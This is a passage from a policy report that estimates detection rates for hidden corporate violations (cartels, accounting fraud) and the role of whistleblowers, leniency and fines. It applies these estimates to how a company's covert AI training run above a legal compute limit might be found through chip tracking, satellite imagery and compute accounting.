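s · (1 − d) · s · d

where d is the yearly chance of detection and s is the chance that the company remains catchable from one year to the next. Ormosi looked for the values that made the whole set of records most likely, and let the detection rate vary from year to year.

The estimated chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, the published version extends the data to 588 companies and to 2009, and its estimates are usually between 10% and 20%. These estimates are close to those based on duration, although the method uses different information and does not assume a constant detection rate.

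Only 29% of companies remained catchable in the year after they were caught, compared with 88% in later years. The other 71% may have stopped fixing prices, learned to hide it better, or closed down. The data don't show which, though the difference matters a lot to regulators.

The calculation cannot include companies that the Commission has never caught. They are presumably harder to catch, so Ormosi treats the estimates as upper limits on the chance of detection. Large companies with many divisions also have more chances to appear twice, which raises the estimates further. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, however, a 2018 study by Park and others criticised the method for ignoring companies that stop colluding for a time. The method counts those years as successful hiding even though the company had nothing to hide, so it makes detection look less likely than it is.

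### Arthur Andersen's former clients

The best way to learn how much investigators miss would be to choose companies regardless of suspicion and search them thoroughly. Something close to this happened in late 2001, when the scandal over the energy company Enron destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all had to replace it. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls).

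*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it cannot have deterred them from starting these frauds.

The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies. The second is that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of their fraud. In that case,

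share normally detected = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate at former Andersen clients)

If fraud came to light at 5% of the other companies and 15% of Andersen's former clients, for example, normal scrutiny would have found one fraud in three. Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
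| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. From this, they estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

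The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well, despite Andersen's reputation. After adjusting for size, debt, profits and industry, Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. The two groups also did not differ significantly in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. This suggests that the scrutiny did not merely expose frauds a little earlier than usual, since that would have left fewer to find among Andersen's former clients in those years.

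The second assumption is almost certainly too strong. An earlier study estimated that about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the new auditors missed any fraud, normal detection is even worse than estimated, so Dyck and colleagues call 33% an upper limit. However, nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that other auditors would have let pass. Most cases in the sample were corrections of accounts, which need not involve fraud, and the alleged securities frauds ended in settlements rather than verdicts. If some of the extra cases were not real fraud, normal detection is better than estimated.

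Dyck and colleagues interpret the result as the share of frauds that investigators catch in normal times. But the comparison covers only 25 months, so strictly it measures the chance that a fraud already under way will come to light within that period. A one-third chance over 25 months corresponds to a constant exposure rate of about 19% a year, close to the estimates for cartels.

### From price-fixing to a technical limit

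| Study | Evidence | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | Durations of US cartels | 13–17% a year | Collapse; cartels never caught |
| Combe and colleagues | Durations of EU cartels | About 13% a year | The same |
| Galano and García Oré | Durations of Peruvian cartels | 25% a year | The same |
| Harrington and Wei | Durations of US cartels, with a correction for bias | 17% a year end for any reason | The split between collapse and discovery |
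| Ormosi | Repeat offenders in the EU | Usually 10–20% a year | Companies never caught |
| Dyck and colleagues | Former Andersen clients | One-third of frauds | Fraud that the extra scrutiny also missed |

Of these methods, only the Andersen comparison includes companies that nobody had previously suspected. Harrington and Wei correct for undetected cartels, but they have to assume how those cartels behave. The other methods cover only violations or companies that authorities caught.

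Guessing what share of cartels authorities ever find allows a lower estimate of the yearly discovery rate. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published opinions on this share, most of them between 10% and 33%. If 17% of cartels end each year and authorities find a third of them, Harrington and Wei's formula gives a discovery rate of about 6% a year. If authorities find only a tenth, the rate is just under 2%. These opinions are weak evidence, and some may rest on the same misreading as the court brief. But Davies and Ormosi also estimate, on what they call cautious assumptions, that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

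Secretly training a model above a legal limit differs from running a cartel because a company can do it alone and without cheating customers. A cartel needs rival companies to cooperate, and any of them may confess in return for leniency. It also overcharges customers, who then have a reason to complain. Accounting fraud is a closer match because one company can commit it, but that company must keep publishing false figures for auditors and investors to examine. A company that never declared a training run would not have to publish false figures about it.

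Other differences would make covert training easier to find. Fixing prices or falsifying accounts takes few physical resources, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments may also watch for dangerous AI more closely than for price-fixing. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so the rates for cartels and fraud can serve only as a starting point.

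### Years of secrecy and months of training

The most important difference is that cartels and the Volkswagen and Princess violations ran for years, while a training run can be over in weeks or months. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about nine months to reach California's threshold, and 100,000 would take about four weeks.

At an exposure rate of 15% a year, about 93% of violations stay hidden for at least six months and about 47% for at least five years. The table shows the share that would come to light within a given time at this and other rates.

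| Exposure rate | Where the rate comes from | One month | Six months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Authorities find one cartel in ten | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 6% a year | Authorities find one cartel in three | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |
| 15% a year | Cartel durations in the US and EU | 1.2% | 7% | 53% |
| 30% a year | Slightly above the estimate for Peru | 2.5% | 14% | 78% |

Even at the highest of these rates, about six in seven violators would go undetected for six months. A regulator would need a rate of about 1.4 a year, more than nine times the usual estimate for cartels, to have a 50% chance of detecting a six-month training run before it ended. At that rate, three-quarters of violations would be detected within a year of starting.

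These figures assume that a violation is as likely to come to light in its first month as in its fifth year, and the evidence on this is mixed. Galano and García Oré tested a more flexible model and found signs that the exposure rate falls as cartels age, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the same average duration, their model implies that about 20% of Peruvian cartels end within six months, compared with 13% at a constant rate. In American data, the rate may instead rise with age. Bryant and Eckard measured durations in two ways, and Harrington and Wei chose the one that fitted a constant rate better. By the other measure, the most common duration was well above one year, so few cartels came to light in their first months.

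Some detection methods can't work quickly. Scientists needed several years of air measurements to recognise the new emissions of CFC-11, so they had almost no chance of exposing the factories in the first six months. A regulator that relied on such methods would catch even fewer training runs in time than the table suggests.

On the other hand, the company would have something to hide before training began. If it spent 18 months secretly buying chips and preparing a site, then trained for six months, it would have to keep the secret for two years. At 15% a year, the chance of exposure before training ends would be 26%, compared with 7% for the six months of training alone. A regulator that can recognise the preparations therefore has much more time to stop a run.

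The company must also keep the secret after the chips stop running. If investigators remained as likely to discover it then, the chance of exposure within five years of the first purchases would be 53%. That risk might deter a company that cared about fines and its reputation over the long term, but by the end of those five years the company could have been using the forbidden model for three.

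## What exposes hidden violations, and which policies make exposure likelier

The exposure rates for cartels and fraud cover violations revealed by anyone, including employees, journalists, auditors and regulators. To raise those rates, a government needs to know who discovers violations, who reports them, and what would persuade more people to report. Cash awards for informants and leniency for companies that confess both seem to help. Larger fines deter some companies but give the rest a reason to hide their violations more carefully.

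### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and excluded any that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who had prompted its exposure, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than the employee Sherron Watkins.

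The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
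| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Banks | 0% | 0% |

Employees come first partly because they learn about fraud through their normal work. A short seller has to search for it in published accounts, but can make a lot of money by finding it. Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers with 22 cases, but that figure is partly a guess. In 17 of those cases, the only evidence was that unusually many investors had bet against the company shortly before the fraud came out.

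Journalists also gain from exposing fraud. Of 17 who did so, 18% had a better job within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. But they gain little from exposing a minor fraud at an obscure company, which probably explains why the share of frauds they expose is so much higher when cases are weighted by size.

Auditors can see a company's records but have little reason to expose a client. Of the 16 auditors who did so, half lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed the fraud. Banks handle companies' money but exposed none of the frauds, possibly because they have neither a duty nor a clear right to reveal a client's secrets. They may still have quietly turned away customers they suspected.

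These shares would differ for other violations. Analysts and short sellers exposed 28% of the frauds, and both rely heavily on published accounts, which a hidden sale or production process may barely affect. Physical measurement, which exposed Volkswagen and the new CFC-11 emissions, is missing from the list because accounting fraud produces nothing physical to measure.

The shares also don't measure how many frauds stayed hidden, but combining them with an overall exposure rate gives a rough estimate of how often employees expose fraud. Employees exposed 26 of all 216 frauds, or 12%. The comparison of Andersen's former clients implied an exposure rate of about 19% a year. If employees account for 12% of exposures, the chance that any employee exposes a given fraud is about 2% a year.

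Insiders play a larger part in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before discovery, compared with six months for those caught by monitoring systems and 24 months for those that came to light through the police.

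But these are mostly frauds against employers, such as false invoices and stolen stock, so the employer usually wants to know about them. An employee who reports a violation that the company profits from is working against the company. When people in the survey reported a fraud informally, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, which would achieve little if the supervisor had ordered the violation. The survey therefore probably makes insiders look more useful, and exposure look faster, than they would be in a case like Volkswagen's.

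ACFE also reports that frauds lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report them and 17 months at those without one. Frauds lasted half as long and cost half as much at organisations that carried out surprise audits as at those that did not. Well-run organisations are more likely to have such safeguards and may catch fraud sooner for other reasons, so these differences do not prove that the safeguards work.

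### What happens to people who speak

Most insiders have good reasons to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, having to resign or losing responsibilities. In 37% of all employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in the next ten years.

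*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined a much larger group, using lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This American law of 1863 lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the federal government and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered if the case succeeds. Over a third of the employees who sued said their company had fired them. About 16% reported harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

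The employees also said that when they first raised the problem at work, most companies ignored it, 10% tried to cover it up and only 6% opened an internal investigation. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, so they may exaggerate. But an employee who expects such a response could reasonably doubt that a complaint would achieve anything.

Whistleblowers' careers recovered better than Dyck and colleagues' cases suggest. Dey and colleagues found the online career profiles of 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to get a new job. For 52%, the new job was at least as good as the old one. In a larger sample, whistleblowers earned 7% to 9% less than similar colleagues one, five and ten years after filing, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The researchers found no meaningful increase in divorces or other social problems.

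The true loss of income could be larger. Dey and colleagues could not see people's salaries, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but kept the same house would show no loss. Both studies also cover only people who chose to speak. Those who expected to suffer most presumably stayed silent, so the average insider may have more to fear than these figures suggest.

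Complicity can lead an insider to stay quiet or to talk. Dyck and colleagues judged that fear of legal trouble may have motivated about 35% of the named whistleblowers. But confessing did not always protect them. Weston Smith, a vice-president who exposed the fraud at the healthcare company HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence and had to pay $6.9 million.

Legal protection against dismissal may not be enough to change this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened such protection at American listed companies in 2002, but employees exposed 18% of frauds before the act and 13% afterwards. This is weak evidence that protection failed, because the later period included only 38 frauds. Auditors' share also rose from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced employees' share even if they had reported as often as before. Still, protection covers only a whistleblower's current job, so it does not help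 if other companies refuse to hire them or the fraud bankrupts their employer.

### What cash awards change

Awards offer insiders something in return for these risks. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in each industry. But the healthcare figure represents only seven of 17 cases.

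Dey and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. American appeals courts sometimes interpret the False Claims Act in ways that increase the possible award or give whistleblowers more power in settlement talks. Each ruling binds only the lower courts in its region. The researchers used more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to compare courts bound by three such rulings with courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling.

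Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected courts, and the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. The rise in the share of settlements suggests that larger awards did not mainly attract baseless claims, which should have lowered it. The longer investigations are harder to interpret, because they could simply mean that the department had more work than it could handle. The rulings only improved awards that already existed, so these results do not show what happens when a government first introduces them.

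The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme under which the SEC, which enforces securities law, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The programme covered all American listed companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group for comparison. Berger and Lee used companies that were already exposed to paid informants under state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false-claims acts, which could cover fraud against a state pension fund that owned a company's shares. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for companies in which those funds had invested.

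After the programme began in 2011, the estimated probability of fraud at companies newly exposed to it fell by 12% to 22% relative to this comparison group. The state laws had reduced the probability by 11.5%, and by more where awards were more generous. These are percentages of the original rate, so if ten in every 100 companies had been committing fraud, about eight or nine would still have been committing it.

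Berger and Lee could not observe undetected fraud, so they relied on the F-score, which estimates the chance of manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, they calculated it for more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. A company might also have lowered its score by hiding manipulation better, so some of the apparent deterrence could be better concealment. In their survey of the research, Spagnolo and Nyreröd nevertheless call the evidence on award programmes "rather encouraging".

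American law also rewards seafarers who report illegal pollution from ships. A court can give them up to half of the fine. Awards suit this offence because a crew member's photographs may be the only good evidence. The engineer in the *Caribbean Princess* case received $1 million, but it is unclear whether the prospect of money led to the exposure. The engineer went first to the British authorities, and other crew members had not exposed the discharges in earlier years, though they too could have sought an award.

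Even a successful award programme would do little to expose short violations before they end. Suppose awards tripled the chance that employees expose a given fraud, from 2% to 6% a year, and changed nothing else. The overall exposure rate would rise from 19% to 23% a year, but the chance of exposing a six-month violation before it ended would rise only from roughly 10% to 12%. Awards might still deter some violations, as Berger and Lee's results suggest.

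### Objections to awards

Critics fear that awards encourage false reports. The SEC received more than 52,000 tips in the first ten years of its programme and paid 214 whistleblowers, according to Chicago Booth. That is about one whistleblower for every 240 tips, but some of the other tips may have been accurate without leading to a large penalty. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos report in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, that only 30% of False Claims Act cases ended in a settlement.

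Dyck and colleagues reply that 37% of shareholder lawsuits against large healthcare companies were frivolous, compared with 58% in other industries. They counted a lawsuit as frivolous if it failed their tests for a serious case. This comparison is weak evidence about employees seeking awards, because shareholders filed the lawsuits. The rise in settlements after the appeals-court rulings is better evidence, and it suggests that larger awards do not lower the average quality of claims. A regulator still needs enough staff to sort through more claims.

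Another concern is that employees will go straight to the government, leaving companies no chance to correct mistakes quickly. About half of whistleblowers under the False Claims Act had reported the problem internally first, and the appeals-court rulings did not reduce that share. Employees were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so bypassing them was often sensible. If managers are deliberately hiding a violation, an internal report may mainly prompt them to destroy the evidence.

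Late payment is a harder objection to answer. Whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample won $35 million and $70 million, but their cases took five and ten years. Most awards are much smaller. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower can expect about $140,000, which would cover an income loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, however, $140,000 paid after ten years is worth only about $54,000 at the start. The income lost over those ten years is worth about $40,000 on the same basis, so the award exceeds the loss by only about $14,000.

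The $140,000 is also an average over people who win and people who get nothing. If only the 30% of cases that settle pay an award, a typical whistleblower has a 70% chance of losing income and getting no award. A government could reduce this risk by paying a smaller, fixed sum as soon as it confirms that the information is useful. It could also guarantee a minimum award where the law allows only small fines, since a percentage of a small fine would persuade few people to report.

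Chicago Booth cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the SEC's programme often ignored its own rules, kept much of its work secret and enriched law firms that had hired former SEC officials. Secrecy protects informants but makes it hard for them to judge whether they would be paid fairly.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes make a similar offer to companies. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation had started. The offer works partly because each member has to worry that another will confess first.

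Suppose a company expects another $100 million in profit from a cartel and would pay a $500 million fine if it were exposed. If the authorities have a 15% chance of discovering the cartel, the expected fine is $75 million, and the company stays silent. Now suppose it also sees a 10% chance that another member will confess. The chance of exposure rises to

1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 23.5%

and the expected fine to $117.5 million. The company now does better by confessing, if immunity reduces its fine to zero. Other members can make the same calculation, which makes each of them more nervous still.

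Leniency programmes are hard to evaluate because nobody can count hidden cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) instead infers their effects from the number of cartels that authorities discover. Discoveries should jump when a successful programme begins, because existing cartels become easier to catch, and later fall below their old level if fewer new ones form. Miller tested this on all US price-fixing indictments over 20 years, and the results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

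Europe's experience looks similar. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) reports that 60 of 89 European Commission cases began with a company asking for leniency. It also finds that cartel discoveries generally surge after a programme starts and then fall, which it attributes to deterrence. The fall could also occur if the remaining cartels became better at hiding.

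How long cartels last helps to separate these explanations. If leniency works, the weakest cartels should collapse as soon as it is introduced, so those discovered soon afterwards should be unusually long-lived. Later cartels should be shorter-lived because their members confess sooner. Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, found this pattern in European and American data. But only five of the 126 European cartels had formed after the Commission improved its programme in 2002, so the evidence for the long-term effect came mainly from 40 American ones. Recent cartels can also look short-lived because the longest-lasting ones are still hidden.

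In a model by Harrington and Chang (2012), a leniency programme can increase the number of cartels if penalties are low and cases with a confession take as much work as other cases. Prosecutors spend time on the companies that confess, which leaves less for cartels in which nobody has confessed.

Leniency is less effective against a company acting alone, because no fellow cartel member can confess first. But its suppliers or contractors may know what it is doing, as IAV did at Volkswagen, and a government could offer immunity to whichever company confessed first. Awards for employees who report violations create a similar race inside a single company. Berger and Lee note that prosecutors and the SEC treat companies better if they report themselves, so managers have a reason to find and disclose a violation before an employee does.

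### Fines, prison and trade bans

A larger fine makes a violation less attractive, but it also makes concealment more valuable. A company that has decided to break the law will choose the method of hiding that minimises

c + p · F

where c is the cost of hiding, p the chance of getting caught and F the fine. Suppose basic concealment costs nothing and leaves a 30% chance of getting caught, while an elaborate scheme costs $20 million and reduces the chance to 10%.

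| Fine | Cost with basic concealment | Cost with elaborate concealment | Chance of getting caught with the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $15 million | $25 million | 30% |
| $500 million | $150 million | $70 million | 10% |

The larger fine would stop a company that expected to gain $40 million from the violation, because its cheapest option now costs $70 million. A company that expected to gain $100 million would go ahead under either fine, but under the larger one it would hide the violation better, cutting its chance of getting caught by two-thirds. A government that raises fines therefore has to improve detection too, or it will catch a smaller share of the violations that remain.

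Volkswagen and ZTE behaved like the second company, since they kept hiding their violations after their own staff had described the likely penalties. But companies deterred by large fines never appear in such records, so these cases cannot show that fines fail in general.

Harrington, who also studied how long cartels last, doubts that fines and damages are high enough to deter many cartels. Harrington puts the fine in Chile at around $25 million per defendant, while one cartel there covered about $1 billion a year in chicken sales. Prison punishes managers whom a fine on the company might never affect. In the United States, the share of people in convicted cartels who went to jail rose from 37% in the 1990s to around 70% after 2010. The threat of prison also gives each manager a stronger reason to confess first, but only if prosecutors are lenient with whoever does.

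A ban on doing business can hurt a company more than any fine it could afford. Early in 2018, the Commerce Department asked ZTE for proof that it had disciplined the employees involved in its illegal sales. ZTE admitted that it had paid full bonuses to employees it claimed to have punished. On 15 April the department activated the suspended denial order, a seven-year ban.

The ban nearly closed ZTE, but it lasted only three months. It hurt American suppliers and ZTE employees who had done nothing wrong, and it became part of wider trade talks between the United States and China. In May, President Trump said publicly that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business. The Commerce Department reached a new settlement with ZTE in June and lifted the ban in July, once ZTE had paid.

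The ban achieved more in three months than the 2017 fines had in a year. ZTE had to replace its board and senior management, most of whom had kept their jobs after the first settlement. But other large companies may have learned from the quick reversal that a government will not keep such a ban in place for long. If executives expect that, the threat of a three-month ban may deter them almost as well as the threat of a seven-year one, and it would be easier to carry out.

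The new settlement also made future violations easier to detect. ZTE had to pay for a team of compliance specialists, selected by the Commerce Department, who reported to both the department and the company. They were to stay for ten years, with another suspended ban in force throughout. The department had caught ZTE's last lie by asking for proof that it had disciplined its staff, and the specialists could now check such claims from inside the company.

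## What a covert AI training run would leave for others to find

The compliance specialists who joined ZTE after its second settlement knew which company to watch and could work inside it, but a regulator looking for covert AI training may not know which company to suspect. It would have to start with what outsiders can see, which depends on where the company trains the model and what it does with the model afterwards.

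### Sold, kept in-house or disguised

A company might train a model in breach of a limit and then sell access to it. This would be closest to the Volkswagen case, because anyone could buy the product and test it. But the West Virginia researchers measured NOx in the same units as the legal limit, whereas tests of an AI model give only a rough idea of its training compute. Testers might notice that a model was far better than its reported training would explain, but they couldn't measure the violation directly.

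If the company used the model only in-house, outsiders would have to look for the chips, the building and the power supply, much as scientists looked for gas from Chinese factories they couldn't visit. Buying the chips could also leave records like those that exposed ZTE.

The company could instead do the forbidden work at a data centre that inspectors already knew about, and describe it as a permitted run. The nearest precedent is the *Caribbean Princess*. The Coast Guard knew about the ship, its separator and its meter, and the engineers lied only about how they used them. Satellite images and sales records would be little help, because inspectors would already know the data centre existed.

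| Form of covert training | Closest precedent | What outsiders could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run, model sold | Volkswagen | The model, through a customer's account | Ability is a poor guide to training compute |
| Hidden run, model used in-house | CFC-11 factories, and ZTE for buying the chips | Chip sales, buildings, cooling, power | Lawful data centres leave the same traces |
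| Forbidden work at a declared site | Princess | Logs, code and chip records, if the company or the law gives access | From outside, the site looks normal |

A company could also combine these forms, for instance by using a model in-house for a year before selling it. Testers then could not examine the model until long after its training had ended.

### Following the chips

Chips are a good place to start because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. CFC-11, the banned gas, was much harder to control at its source because some Chinese foam makers could produce it themselves.

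*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. As several data centres become able to share one training run, the size of any single building will also be a weaker guide to what its owner can train. Inspectors could count the existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and use visits and cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips could also report their own location, but manufacturers would probably have to make them harder to tamper with first.

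Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips, 78% of the world total, to an owner. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But the data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15% of all chips, or around three million.

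Finding a data centre doesn't necessarily reveal who uses it either. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI warns that they sometimes keep these deals secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A regulator would also need records from the firm that rents out the computing.

Chip buyers also leave traces in published contracts. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, draws on contracts awarded at Chinese universities, including one for a facial recognition server. US rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS finds gaps in enforcement and wants stricter checks on intermediaries. Published contracts are more likely to expose a careless buyer than one that is trying to hide.

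### Buildings, cooling and power

Epoch AI finds data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local documents. Its researchers look especially at cooling equipment, which stands around large AI data centres or on their roofs. They count the units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that estimate the site's power and computing capacity. 404 Media reports that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Such an estimate is accurate enough to reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not to show that a known one is doing 20% more computing than its owner reports.

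The 10-megawatt threshold for reliable satellite detection, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, also depends on cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre of that power can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. Less powerful data centres use cooling equipment common on ordinary buildings, so satellites may miss them.

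The evidence for the exact threshold is thin, because it comes from one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the test did not involve anyone trying to hide a data centre. They cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal.

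Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for data centres, if power companies cooperate. Data centres use a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Some cryptocurrency mines and factories have similar demand, so the records alone would not identify an AI data centre, but they could give inspectors a list short enough to check. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, although this is probably too low. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, so including smaller sites would make the list far longer.

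How useful these methods are to a regulator depends on where it sets the limit. The table shows roughly how many H100s a company would need to reach different amounts of training compute in six months, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak.

| Training compute | Where the number comes from | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 160 | 0.16 megawatts |
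| 10^25 FLOP | Notification under the EU AI Act | 1,600 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | Reporting under California's SB 53 | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | Highest bans in recent proposals | 160,000 | 160 megawatts |

Satellites would be a strong check on a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, but almost useless if the limit were 10^24. Improving algorithms would push the authority to keep lowering its limit towards that level. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and monitoring known sites to hold up better than searching for hidden sites, because inspectors can follow individual chips even when a violation requires only a few.

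### Accounting for known chips

At a declared site, inspectors know how many chips there are but must find out what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors check parts of it, for instance by rerunning a declared job and comparing the results. If the verified work leaves too little chip time for a forbidden run, the site has complied.

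Inspectors have to verify a larger share of the work at a larger site. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak performs about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of this work, about 5 × 10^23 operations remain unexplained, half the amount that the proposed treaty would ban. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5% would be five times the banned amount, so inspectors would have to verify about 99% of the work to rule out a violation. The unexplained amount also grows every month, and even the smaller site would pass the treaty's limit after two months.

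Inspectors who rerun a job produce a new result to check against the company's records, which avoids the problem on Princess's ships, where the two records being compared had the same origin. But they need the company's code and data, and a computer that both sides trust to keep them secret. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. They also doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, though temporary access to the code would make this easier. They think more physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

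### What the finished model could reveal

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on AI research. One is to test models for gains in ability that their developers' declared work cannot explain. A regulator could use such a gain to decide which company to question, as regulators did with the high emissions readings from Volkswagen's cars. The gain would not prove a violation, because the company might have found a better algorithm or better data.

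A model may also contain clues about the hardware that trained it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Blackwell chips are newer than the H100, and Chinese companies cannot import them without a US licence. If the method is reliable, investigators could find evidence of smuggled chips without visiting a data centre.

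Identifying the type of chip would be less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because investigators couldn't tell from it who owned the chips or how many operations they performed. If a company used legally bought chips to exceed the limit, the fingerprints wouldn't show that it had done so. Neither kind of test is possible if the company keeps the model to itself.

### Research leaves fewer traces

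Before a large training run, developers test ideas in smaller experiments. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. According to an earlier study, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. That total is a tenth of the lowest threshold in the proposed treaty. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computer clusters of this size.

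Many ideas that succeed in small experiments, however, fail in larger models, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore have to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. A company preparing a forbidden run might do its early research unnoticed but become more noticeable as the run approached.

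A law that limits only training compute would not forbid early research. But a government might also have to restrict some research to keep the limit effective as algorithms improve, and violations of that restriction would leave much less physical evidence.

### How much a government might hide

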